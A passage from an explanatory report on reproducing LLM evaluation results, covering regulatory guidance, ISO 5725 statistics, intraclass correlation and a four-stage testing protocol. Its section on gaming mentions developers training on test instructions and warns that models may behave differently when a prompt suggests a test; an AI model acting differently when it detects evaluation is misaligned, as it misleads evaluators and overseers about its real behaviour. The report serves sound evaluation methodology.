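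The rule describes a trend across models, so an effect can expire and still be strong in a particular model. A tester who plans to use that model has to test it directly. Many of the 50 findings were also famous failures that developers had good reason to fix, so they are not a random sample.

### Why an expired claim may have been true

A newer model's success doesn't change what an older one did. The statement that GPT-3.5 invented 55% of its references in one test is as true now as it was in 2023. The broader claim that chatbots usually invent references was reasonable at the time but is no longer true. A claim that language models could never learn to avoid inventing references would have gone beyond the evidence even in 2023.

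Slow publication makes the broader kind of claim especially risky. Turner (2026), in a blog post also called *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, describes a paper from April 2026 which reported that doctoral students outperformed generative AI on certain exam questions. The paper tested only GPT-4o, a model from 2024. It acknowledges this limitation, and Turner does not object to its design, but a reader who saw only the headline result would learn little about the models available when it was published.

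An effect can also disappear because developers responded to the publication. In Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* (2026), the computer scientist Mark Finlayson says AI companies spend their time on models that respond to observed problems. *LLM The Genius Paradox* (Xu and Ma, 2025) gives counting the r's in "strawberry" as an example of a simple task that models still struggled with. A later model might answer correctly because it was better at counting letters, or because its training data repeated the question and answer many times.

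New words can separate these explanations in a way that repeating the original prompt can't. MIT's *Reasoning skills of large language models are often overestimated* describes a study that included arithmetic in other bases among its unfamiliar tasks. New sums can serve the same purpose there, and they are easy to generate. In base 8, for example, 47 + 35 is 104.

Some findings may have been exaggerated from the start. Suppose the true effect in the original model was 20 points, but the researchers measured 40 by chance. If newer models show 8 points, e is 8/40 = 0.2 and the finding expires, although the true effect has only fallen to 8/20, or 0.4, of its former size. To check whether the original result was exaggerated, someone would have to rerun the original test on the original model. If older models in the panel still show a strong effect and newer ones do not, that is also good evidence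 of a real decline.

### Whether claims about reasoning can be refuted

Queen and Zou could test the findings on their list. Mossel (2026), in *The Refutability Gap*, argues that many reports of machine reasoning cannot be tested, and so fail the philosopher Karl Popper's requirement that a scientific statement be open to refutation. Mossel points to the unsearchable training data, model updates and missing transcripts mentioned earlier, and to the tendency of reports to leave out failed attempts. Even if the training data were searchable, a search might not settle whether a discovery is new, because the same idea could appear there in another language or formulation.

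Mossel therefore wants four things to be public: the training algorithm, the training data with an effective search tool, the resulting model, and the full transcript of the interaction. The transcript may have to cover several chats, because many systems carry summaries from one conversation to the next, and a hint in one chat could influence an answer in a later one.

The objection about updates doesn't apply to open models, because anyone who keeps the weights and a run record can repeat the test years later. Mossel is right about hosted models, as Sarkar's loss of half the ranking shows. Saved outputs let others check the grades and calculations, but they can't show what the model would have done on other questions or with other random draws.

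The objection about novelty is weaker for famous open problems. OpenAI's ten results include the first construction of a non-sofic group, an infinite group that finite permutations cannot approximate in a certain sense. Another result concerns how many points are needed to guarantee a triangle of a single colour when each pair of points is joined by a line in one of k colours. With two colours, six points are enough, and OpenAI proved that the number grows faster than exponentially in k. Gowers, a mathematician who follows this field closely, had not necessarily expected to live to see a solution.

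It is hard to believe that the training data contained complete solutions to such problems that nobody had noticed. It may have contained parts of the arguments, since human mathematicians also build on published ideas. The objection is stronger for obscure results, where a forgotten paper in another language could well contain the answer.

When a proof has been formally checked and has a Lean certificate, as for the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, anyone can confirm the theorem without repeating the run or having access to the model. But the certificate doesn't show how much help people gave or how often the model failed.

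The failed attempts matter most for judging whether the model would succeed again. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem has a 95% chance of at least one success in 300 attempts. If its developer publishes only the success, readers can't distinguish it from a model that solves the problem every time. They could with a full log of attempts, which the developer could publish without releasing the model or its training data.

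Claims about test scores don't require Mossel's complete list, since anyone who can run the model can refute them. Claims that AI has made researchers more productive are harder to test, because they depend on what the same people would have achieved without it. Even a perfect transcript can't show that, so someone would have to compare researchers who use the model with researchers who don't.

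## Writing a reproducibility standard

A reproducibility standard states in advance which conditions may change, how many runs each laboratory must make, and how large a difference between their results is acceptable. Without these rules, if one laboratory reports a pass@1 of 96% and another 93%, people can justify calling the result either agreement or a failed replication. Official guidance now covers conditions and repeated runs in some detail, but it mostly leaves the acceptable difference to the tester.

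### What official rules require

The EU's AI Act legally requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them for systemic risks, such as helping with cyberattacks or escaping human control. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the European Commission has been able to demand access to a model for evaluation since August 2, 2026. It can also fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

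Most of the detail on how to evaluate is in a voluntary code written by independent experts. According to *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025), developers who sign the code can follow it to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have signed all of it, and xAI has signed only the safety chapter. Developers who don't sign must show their compliance in other ways.

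Signatories to the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) promise that their evaluations will have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024) had proposed these three criteria and a fourth, portability, when they found no standards for such evaluations. The chapter defines reproducibility as the ability to get consistent results with the same data, code and test conditions. Metrologists would call most of that repeatability. The chapter lists rerunning a test under different conditions, such as with stronger or weaker prompts, under internal validity instead, as one of several ways a developer "may" demonstrate it. A signatory could therefore rely on other evidence without ever varying the prompts.

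The same list of examples includes reasoning traces, if they are representative of the model's "inner workings" and evaluators can read them. The chapter does not specify how to check whether a trace is representative, which is the purpose of cue tests and resampling. It also covers only systemic risks, so it usually does not apply to a developer's claims about mathematics or logic puzzles.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released the draft AI 800-2 in January 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* described the practices as preliminary and voluntary, and invited comments until March 31. International guidance from July still cites the draft.

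Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) criticizes how the draft treats repeated runs. The draft lists the number of trials per question as a setting and presents it mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The Princeton researchers, who run each task five times, want repeated runs to be a basic requirement. In their study of 14 models, accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025, while their combined measure of reliability improved only marginally. The draft also discusses sensitivity to prompts and warns that an analysis may not account for the prompt's format.

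A second NIST publication, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3), separates benchmark accuracy, which concerns only the questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which concerns all similar questions. Only generalized accuracy requires the question term in the standard error. In one of its examples, a group of models averaged roughly 83% both on word problems about tables and on judging whether logical arguments were valid. The models answered each table question more consistently than each logic question, a difference the averages do not show.

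The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) came out in July, later than AI 800-2 and AI 800-3. The network consists of government bodies from nine countries and the EU, and it wrote this document for outside evaluators. It followed a list of agreed practices and open questions that the members had published in February, as NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) reports. The table compares it with the other two main documents:

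| Document | Status | Repeated runs | Varied prompts | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code, safety chapter | Voluntary, but an accepted way to comply with a binding law | An example of evidence | An example of evidence | Traces are an example of evidence; evaluators get access to them "as appropriate" |
| NIST AI 800-2 | Voluntary draft | A setting to choose | Discusses sensitivity to prompts | Covers benchmarks of all kinds |
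| International network | Voluntary | Recommends several trials per question | Advises testers to improve the prompt and record every change | Asks testers to report the reasoning effort |

The network advises evaluators on improving prompts to find out the most a model can do. Unlike sampling prompts, this shows little about how the model would do with an ordinary user's wording. The document also doesn't cover how to interpret results, so it has no rule for deciding whether two scores agree.

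ISO and IEC are also developing standards for testing AI. NIST has outlined a general framework for AI testing that should fit with their current and future standards. Such standards are normally voluntary unless a law or a contract refers to them.

### How laboratories compare their measurements

Chemists and engineers have long had rules for deciding whether two laboratories agree. The model for such rules is ISO 5725, the series of standards that defines repeatability and reproducibility as used here. To test a method for measuring lead in water, for example, organizers send portions of the same water to several laboratories, often eight to fifteen. Each laboratory follows the same written instructions and repeats the measurement at least twice within a short time.

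The organizers then split the variance into two parts. The repeatability variance, s_r², is the average variance between results from the same laboratory. The between-laboratory variance, s_L², is what remains of the variance of the laboratories' averages after a correction for chance:

$$s_L^2 = s_{\text{averages}}^2 - \frac{s_r^2}{K}, \qquad s_R^2 = s_r^2 + s_L^2$$

Here K is the number of measurements in each laboratory, and s_R² is the reproducibility variance, which applies to single results from different laboratories. The organizers publish both s_r and s_R, so a chemist whose result differs from a colleague's can check whether the difference is normal for this method.

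Suppose five laboratories each run the same downloaded model ten times on the same questions, and their average scores are 60%, 62%, 63%, 64% and 66%. The variance of these averages is 5. If scores within a laboratory have a standard deviation of 4 points, s_r² is 16, s_L² is 5 − 16/10 = 3.4, and s_R² is 19.4. Two results should differ by more than 1.96 × √2 standard deviations only 5% of the time, which gives these limits:

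| Results compared | Same laboratory | Different laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| Single runs | 11.1 points | 12.2 points |
| Averages of ten runs | 3.5 points | 6.2 points |

For single runs, it hardly matters whether the two results come from the same laboratory, because chance dominates. It matters a lot for averages of ten runs. More runs would reduce the 3.5 points almost to zero but could never bring the 6.2 points below 5.1, since they do nothing about the differences between laboratories. (With only five laboratories, s_L is itself a rough estimate.)

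This split applies to language models with little change, and comparing laboratories also helps find gaps in the instructions. When laboratories follow the same instructions and still disagree, the reason is often such a gap. For example, one may have counted replies that reached the token limit as wrong while another left them out. A single team can easily miss the gap because its members share the same habits. Hochlehnert and colleagues came close to the ISO design when they ran unchanged models on five computing clusters, but one team did all the work, so their results reflect differences in equipment and not in how people read the protocol.

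ISO's assumption that laboratories work independently fits less well. Two laboratories that send requests to the same commercial interface share the provider's servers, so they may agree only because the same fault affects both. Two laboratories that replay the same seeds in deterministic mode on identical machines repeat the same measurement, so s_L is zero. The standard therefore has to require new seeds, and preferably a separately written grading program.

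A laboratory also cannot publish one value of s_r for a test and expect it to hold for every model, because a model that scores 95% usually varies less between runs than one that scores 50%. The precision of a chemical method can likewise change with the amount of lead in the water, so ISO reports precision at several levels. A test's publishers could report s_r for a weak, a middling and a strong model. They can also use identical copies of a downloaded model, an advantage over chemists, who can never divide a sample into perfectly equal portions.

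### The intraclass correlation

Some papers summarize reproducibility in a single number, the intraclass correlation (ICC). It is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between the things compared:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{s_{\text{between}}^2}{s_{\text{between}}^2 + s_{\text{within}}^2}$$

If repeated measurements of each model agree perfectly, s_within is zero and the ICC is 1. If only chance separates the models' scores, the ICC is 0.

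*DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) reports an intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) of 0.949 for a test of defeasible reasoning, in which new evidence can overturn a conclusion. For example, someone who hears that Tweety is a bird may conclude that Tweety flies, but should withdraw that conclusion on learning that Tweety is a penguin. A program generates conversations like this about invented things with names like "Kitylu", so that a model can't rely on what it knows about real animals. The program also works out the correct answer after each new fact.

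To test whether scores were stable, Sadhu and colleagues generated 20 sets of 30 conversations for each of two tasks and gave them to eight models. One task involved general rules with exceptions, and the other involved properties that members of a category inherit. They conclude that the scores are "highly reproducible across seeds". The seeds produced new questions, so the experiment measures how much scores depend on the choice of questions. It didn't test whether scores would hold with other prompts or in other laboratories.

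The 0.949 also depends heavily on which scores went into it. It covers 16 combinations of model and task, and the models averaged 69% on the first task and 85% on the second, so part of the "real difference" is simply that one task was easier. The published averages and standard deviations are enough to recalculate the ICC for smaller groups. Variances are in squared percentage points:

| Scores compared | Variance between averages | Variance between question sets | ICC |
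|---|---|---|---|
| Eight models, both tasks | 200.8 | 10.8 | 0.95 |
| Eight models, inheritance task only | 115.6 | 14.1 | 0.89 |
| Six stronger models, inheritance task only | 4.7 | 10.4 | 0.31 |

The noise is almost the same in the first and last rows, equivalent to standard deviations of about 3.3 and 3.2 points, but the range of the models' scores differs. Gemma-4-E4B and Llama-3.1-8B scored 68% and 67% on the inheritance task, while the other six scored between 87% and 93%. A test with this much noise can easily separate those two groups, and including both increases the between-model variance in the ICC's numerator. Adding a model that scored 100% would also raise the ICC by extending the range upward.

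The 0.949 is therefore no guide to choosing between the six stronger models. Gemma-4-31B averaged 93.2% and GPT-5.1 92.1%, but if each answered a different set of 30 conversations, GPT-5.1 would score higher about 40% of the time. If each set had 150 conversations, as in the paper's main evaluation, the variance between sets should fall to about a fifth of its current value and the ICC for these six models should rise to about 0.69.

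The ICC is still useful for showing whether a test can separate a particular group of models. A report should give it together with the list of models and the variation within each model's scores in percentage points. That variation doesn't depend on which other models were tested.

### A protocol in four stages

A standard for a reasoning test can follow the logic of ISO 5725 by changing one group of conditions at a time. Suppose a tester gives an open reasoning model 500 multiplication problems with eight-digit numbers, and the model averages 96.0% correct over ten runs at temperature 0.6. The tester claims that the model solves at least 95% of these problems and that the score is reproducible. The claim needs a minimum score because a model that is consistently wrong also has a reproducible score.

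Before doing anything else, the tester publishes the following plan. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Stage | What changes | Sample | Statistic | Pass rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Identical reruns | Only the seeds | 10 new runs | Difference from the original average; pass^4 | The 95% interval for the difference lies within ±2 points; pass^4 is at least 85% |
| 2. Sampling settings | Temperature 0.3, then 1.0 | 10 runs at each | Difference from the original average | Both 95% intervals lie within ±2 points |
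| 3. Prompts | The wording of the instruction | 30 instructions, one run each | Number of instructions that score more than 3 points below the original average | None do |
| 4. Independent laboratory | Staff, hardware, installation and grading program | 10 runs | Difference between the laboratories' averages | The 95% interval lies within ±3 points |

The rules for stages 1, 2 and 4 require the whole confidence interval to lie within the limits, which makes them harder to pass with few runs. For example, if the average of p(1 − p) is 0.03, where p is the solve rate on a problem, the interval for a difference between two ten-run averages extends 0.7 points either way. With one run on each side, it extends 2.1 points, so the result couldn't pass even if the two scores were identical. A more familiar rule would pass the result if the difference is not statistically significant. That rule is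 easier to pass with few runs, because a laboratory that makes one run will rarely find a significant difference, however unstable the model is.

An interval can also lie only partly within the limits, and the plan should cover that case. A reasonable choice is to call the stage undecided, allow one more batch of runs of a size fixed in the plan, and use a slightly stricter confidence level because the tester gets two chances to pass.

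Stage 3 needs many instructions because it makes a claim about wordings that nobody has tried. If 10% of the instructions that users might write caused a drop of this size, a random sample of 30 would have about a 4% chance (0.9³⁰) of missing them all. With ten instructions, the chance would be 35%. The tester can also base the number on a pilot, using the method that *ReliableEval* (Lior, Habba and colleagues, 2025) proposes for estimating how many rewordings a test needs. One run per instruction is enough here, because chance would almost never move a single run on 500 problems by 3 points. A test with 30 problems would need far more runs per instruction.

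Stage 4 uses one laboratory, which is enough to detect a large discrepancy but not to estimate s_L. A test that many people will rely on should go to several laboratories. The second laboratory should work only from the run record and the published plan. If its staff have to ask the first laboratory how to do something, the record is incomplete, and both laboratories should note what was missing.

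These rules mainly test whether the score recurs. Pass^4 in stage 1 also checks whether correct answers recur. If the claim covers the written working too, the tester should apply a separate rule at every stage to the share of solutions without a false step. Claims that the model reasons in some stronger sense also need the definitions from Lawrence and Maasch's reporting checklist. None of the four stages shows that a trace is faithful.

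### A result that fails at the third stage

Imagine that the tester gets these results:

| Stage | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identical reruns | 95.8%, a difference of −0.2 points (−0.9 to 0.5); pass^4 is 89% | Pass |
| 2. Sampling settings | 96.3% at temperature 0.3, a difference of 0.3 (−0.4 to 1.0); 95.1% at temperature 1.0, a difference of −0.9 (−1.6 to −0.2) | Pass |
| 3. Prompts | 26 instructions within 3 points; the other four are 8.4 to 13.4 points lower | Fail |
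| 4. Independent laboratory | Not run | – |

In stage 2, the drop at temperature 1.0 is statistically significant, since the interval excludes zero. The result still passes because the plan allows differences of up to 2 points, and the drop is almost certainly smaller than that.

The four instructions that failed in stage 3 all ask for a short reply. The tester reads 50 of the wrong answers and confirms that the numbers are wrong, so the grading program marked them correctly. In most of these answers, the model skipped lines of its working. The score is evidently repeatable but depends on whether the user asks for a short reply.

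The model averaged 94.4% over all 30 instructions, only 1.6 points below the original result. The published plan set the rule before the tester saw the data, so the tester cannot use that average to call the score robust. The tester also cannot delete the four instructions and declare that the other 26 passed, because that would be choosing the sample by its results.

The tester can instead claim only that the score is reproducible for instructions that don't ask for a short reply. Stage 3 then needs 30 new instructions of that kind, because the tester used the old ones to form the claim and can't also use them to test it. A second laboratory is worth involving only if the new instructions pass. The failed result is also worth publishing in the meantime. About 13% of the sampled instructions caused a large drop, with a 95% interval from 5% to 30%, which is useful to anyone who plans to let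 users write their own prompts.

### What the runs cost

The full protocol takes 80 runs, including the original ten, and produces 40,000 answers. If answers average 8,000 tokens, the total is 320 million tokens, which would cost $3,200 at an illustrative price of $10 per million. Many research groups can afford this for one model but not for 20, and agents that use tools for hours cost far more per attempt. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises starting with small runs to catch faults before paying for large ones. It leaves open whether a cheaper version of an evaluation can count as good practice.

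Better statistics can replace some of the runs. A direct estimate of pass^60 takes at least 60 attempts at each question. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) fits a distribution of solve rates to all the questions together, then calculates pass^k from it. With ten attempts per question, its estimates of pass^60 were off by 4.9 points on average, compared with 12.0 for putting each question's observed success rate into the formula. When k was no larger than the number of attempts, the method did worse than the direct estimate on two of the three datasets. It therefore suits claims about long series of successes, but an error of 4.9 points is too large for a pass rule with a margin of 2 points.

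Checking the prompts and reading the failures also takes people's time, but cutting that time is risky. The Princeton University researchers found that wrong answer keys in τ-bench, the customer-service test, made agents look worse at judging their own chances of success. An agent that was rightly confident was marked as overconfident. When the researchers kept only verified tasks, these scores improved for almost every agent.

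### Secret questions and closed models

A second laboratory needs the questions to reproduce a result, but publishing them lets developers train on them. For multiplication, the tester can easily avoid this by publishing the program that generates the problems and drawing new ones for each test. DERELAB works the same way. Competition problems and expert questions are too expensive to replace for each test.

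One solution is for a trusted organization to hold the questions privately. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that NIST has started a programme that tests models on data they haven't seen, beginning with large models that process both images and text. But outsiders can't check a secret answer key, and mistakes in the key produce errors that repeat consistently from run to run. The organization could let a second group inspect the questions under a confidentiality agreement, and publish them when it retires the test. It could also publish a digital fingerprint of the file before testing begins, so that anyone can later confirm that nobody changed the questions.

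When evaluators run secret test questions on a provider's servers, the provider can see them. Signatories to the EU Code promise not to store or analyse the inputs and outputs of external evaluators' test runs without permission. They also promise qualified outside evaluators enough access, time and computing power, including for reruns. The European Commission text gives at least 20 business days as a suitable period for most evaluations. These promises help evaluators of systemic risk, but a university group that wants to rerun a logic test has no right to the same confidentiality or access.

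A provider can also end the exercise by withdrawing the model. Signatories have to keep records of their evaluations for at least ten years after they release a model, but this doesn't require them to keep the model available. A standard for commercial models could require the provider to announce a period during which the model will stay unchanged. Otherwise, a laboratory that starts stage 4 six months late may be testing a different model. Many commercial reasoning models also don't let testers set the temperature. If so, the report should mark stage 2 as impossible, not as passed.

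### Gaming the rules

Once a pass mark affects sales, developers have a reason to aim at it. The simplest trick is to run the protocol privately on several versions of a model and publish the one that passes. If each attempt has a 10% chance of passing by luck, ten independent attempts have a 65% chance of producing at least one pass. Registering each attempt beforehand exposes this only if the developer can't run the test in secret, which is another reason to use questions the developer doesn't have.

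A developer could also train a model on the 30 instructions, so for stage 3 somebody else should draw new wordings for each test, ideally from real users' prompts. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science similarly advises testers who adjust prompts or settings to tune on one set of questions and report results on another. It calls ignoring this one of the most common and consequential mistakes. It also warns that models may behave differently when something in the prompt suggests a test. Thirty wordings of "Multiply these numbers" probably all look like a test, so their results could agree and still be a poor predictor of how the model behaves in ordinary use.

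Testers can manipulate the result too, by widening the margins or adding two very weak models to raise the ICC. Publishing the plan, the list of models and every raw output lets readers notice this, though it doesn't prevent it.

### One threshold for every use

The most serious objection is that no single pass mark can suit every use. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), another draft, starts from this view and describes how organizations can build assessments around their own goals. The Princeton researchers give the example of an agent with 90% accuracy, which may be good enough to assist a person who checks its work but not to act alone.

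How much each stage of the invented result matters depends on how the model will be used. A company that will put one fixed instruction into its product has little need for stage 3 and could reasonably adopt the model if stage 4 went well. A company that lets customers write their own instructions should worry about the four instructions that failed. A bank might reject the model at stage 1, because a pass^4 of 89% means that the model would get about one problem in nine wrong at least once in four attempts.

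If every organization chooses its own stages and statistics, however, nobody can compare the results, and a vendor can choose the assessment that its model passes. A standard for language models could avoid this by following ISO 5725, which prescribes how to measure precision but lets users decide how much precision they need. It could fix the four stages and the statistics and require publication, while each user sets the margins. The tester would report a drop of 8.4 to 13.4 points on four of 30 instructions, along with the variation within and between laboratories, and the bank and the software company could apply different limits to the same numbers.
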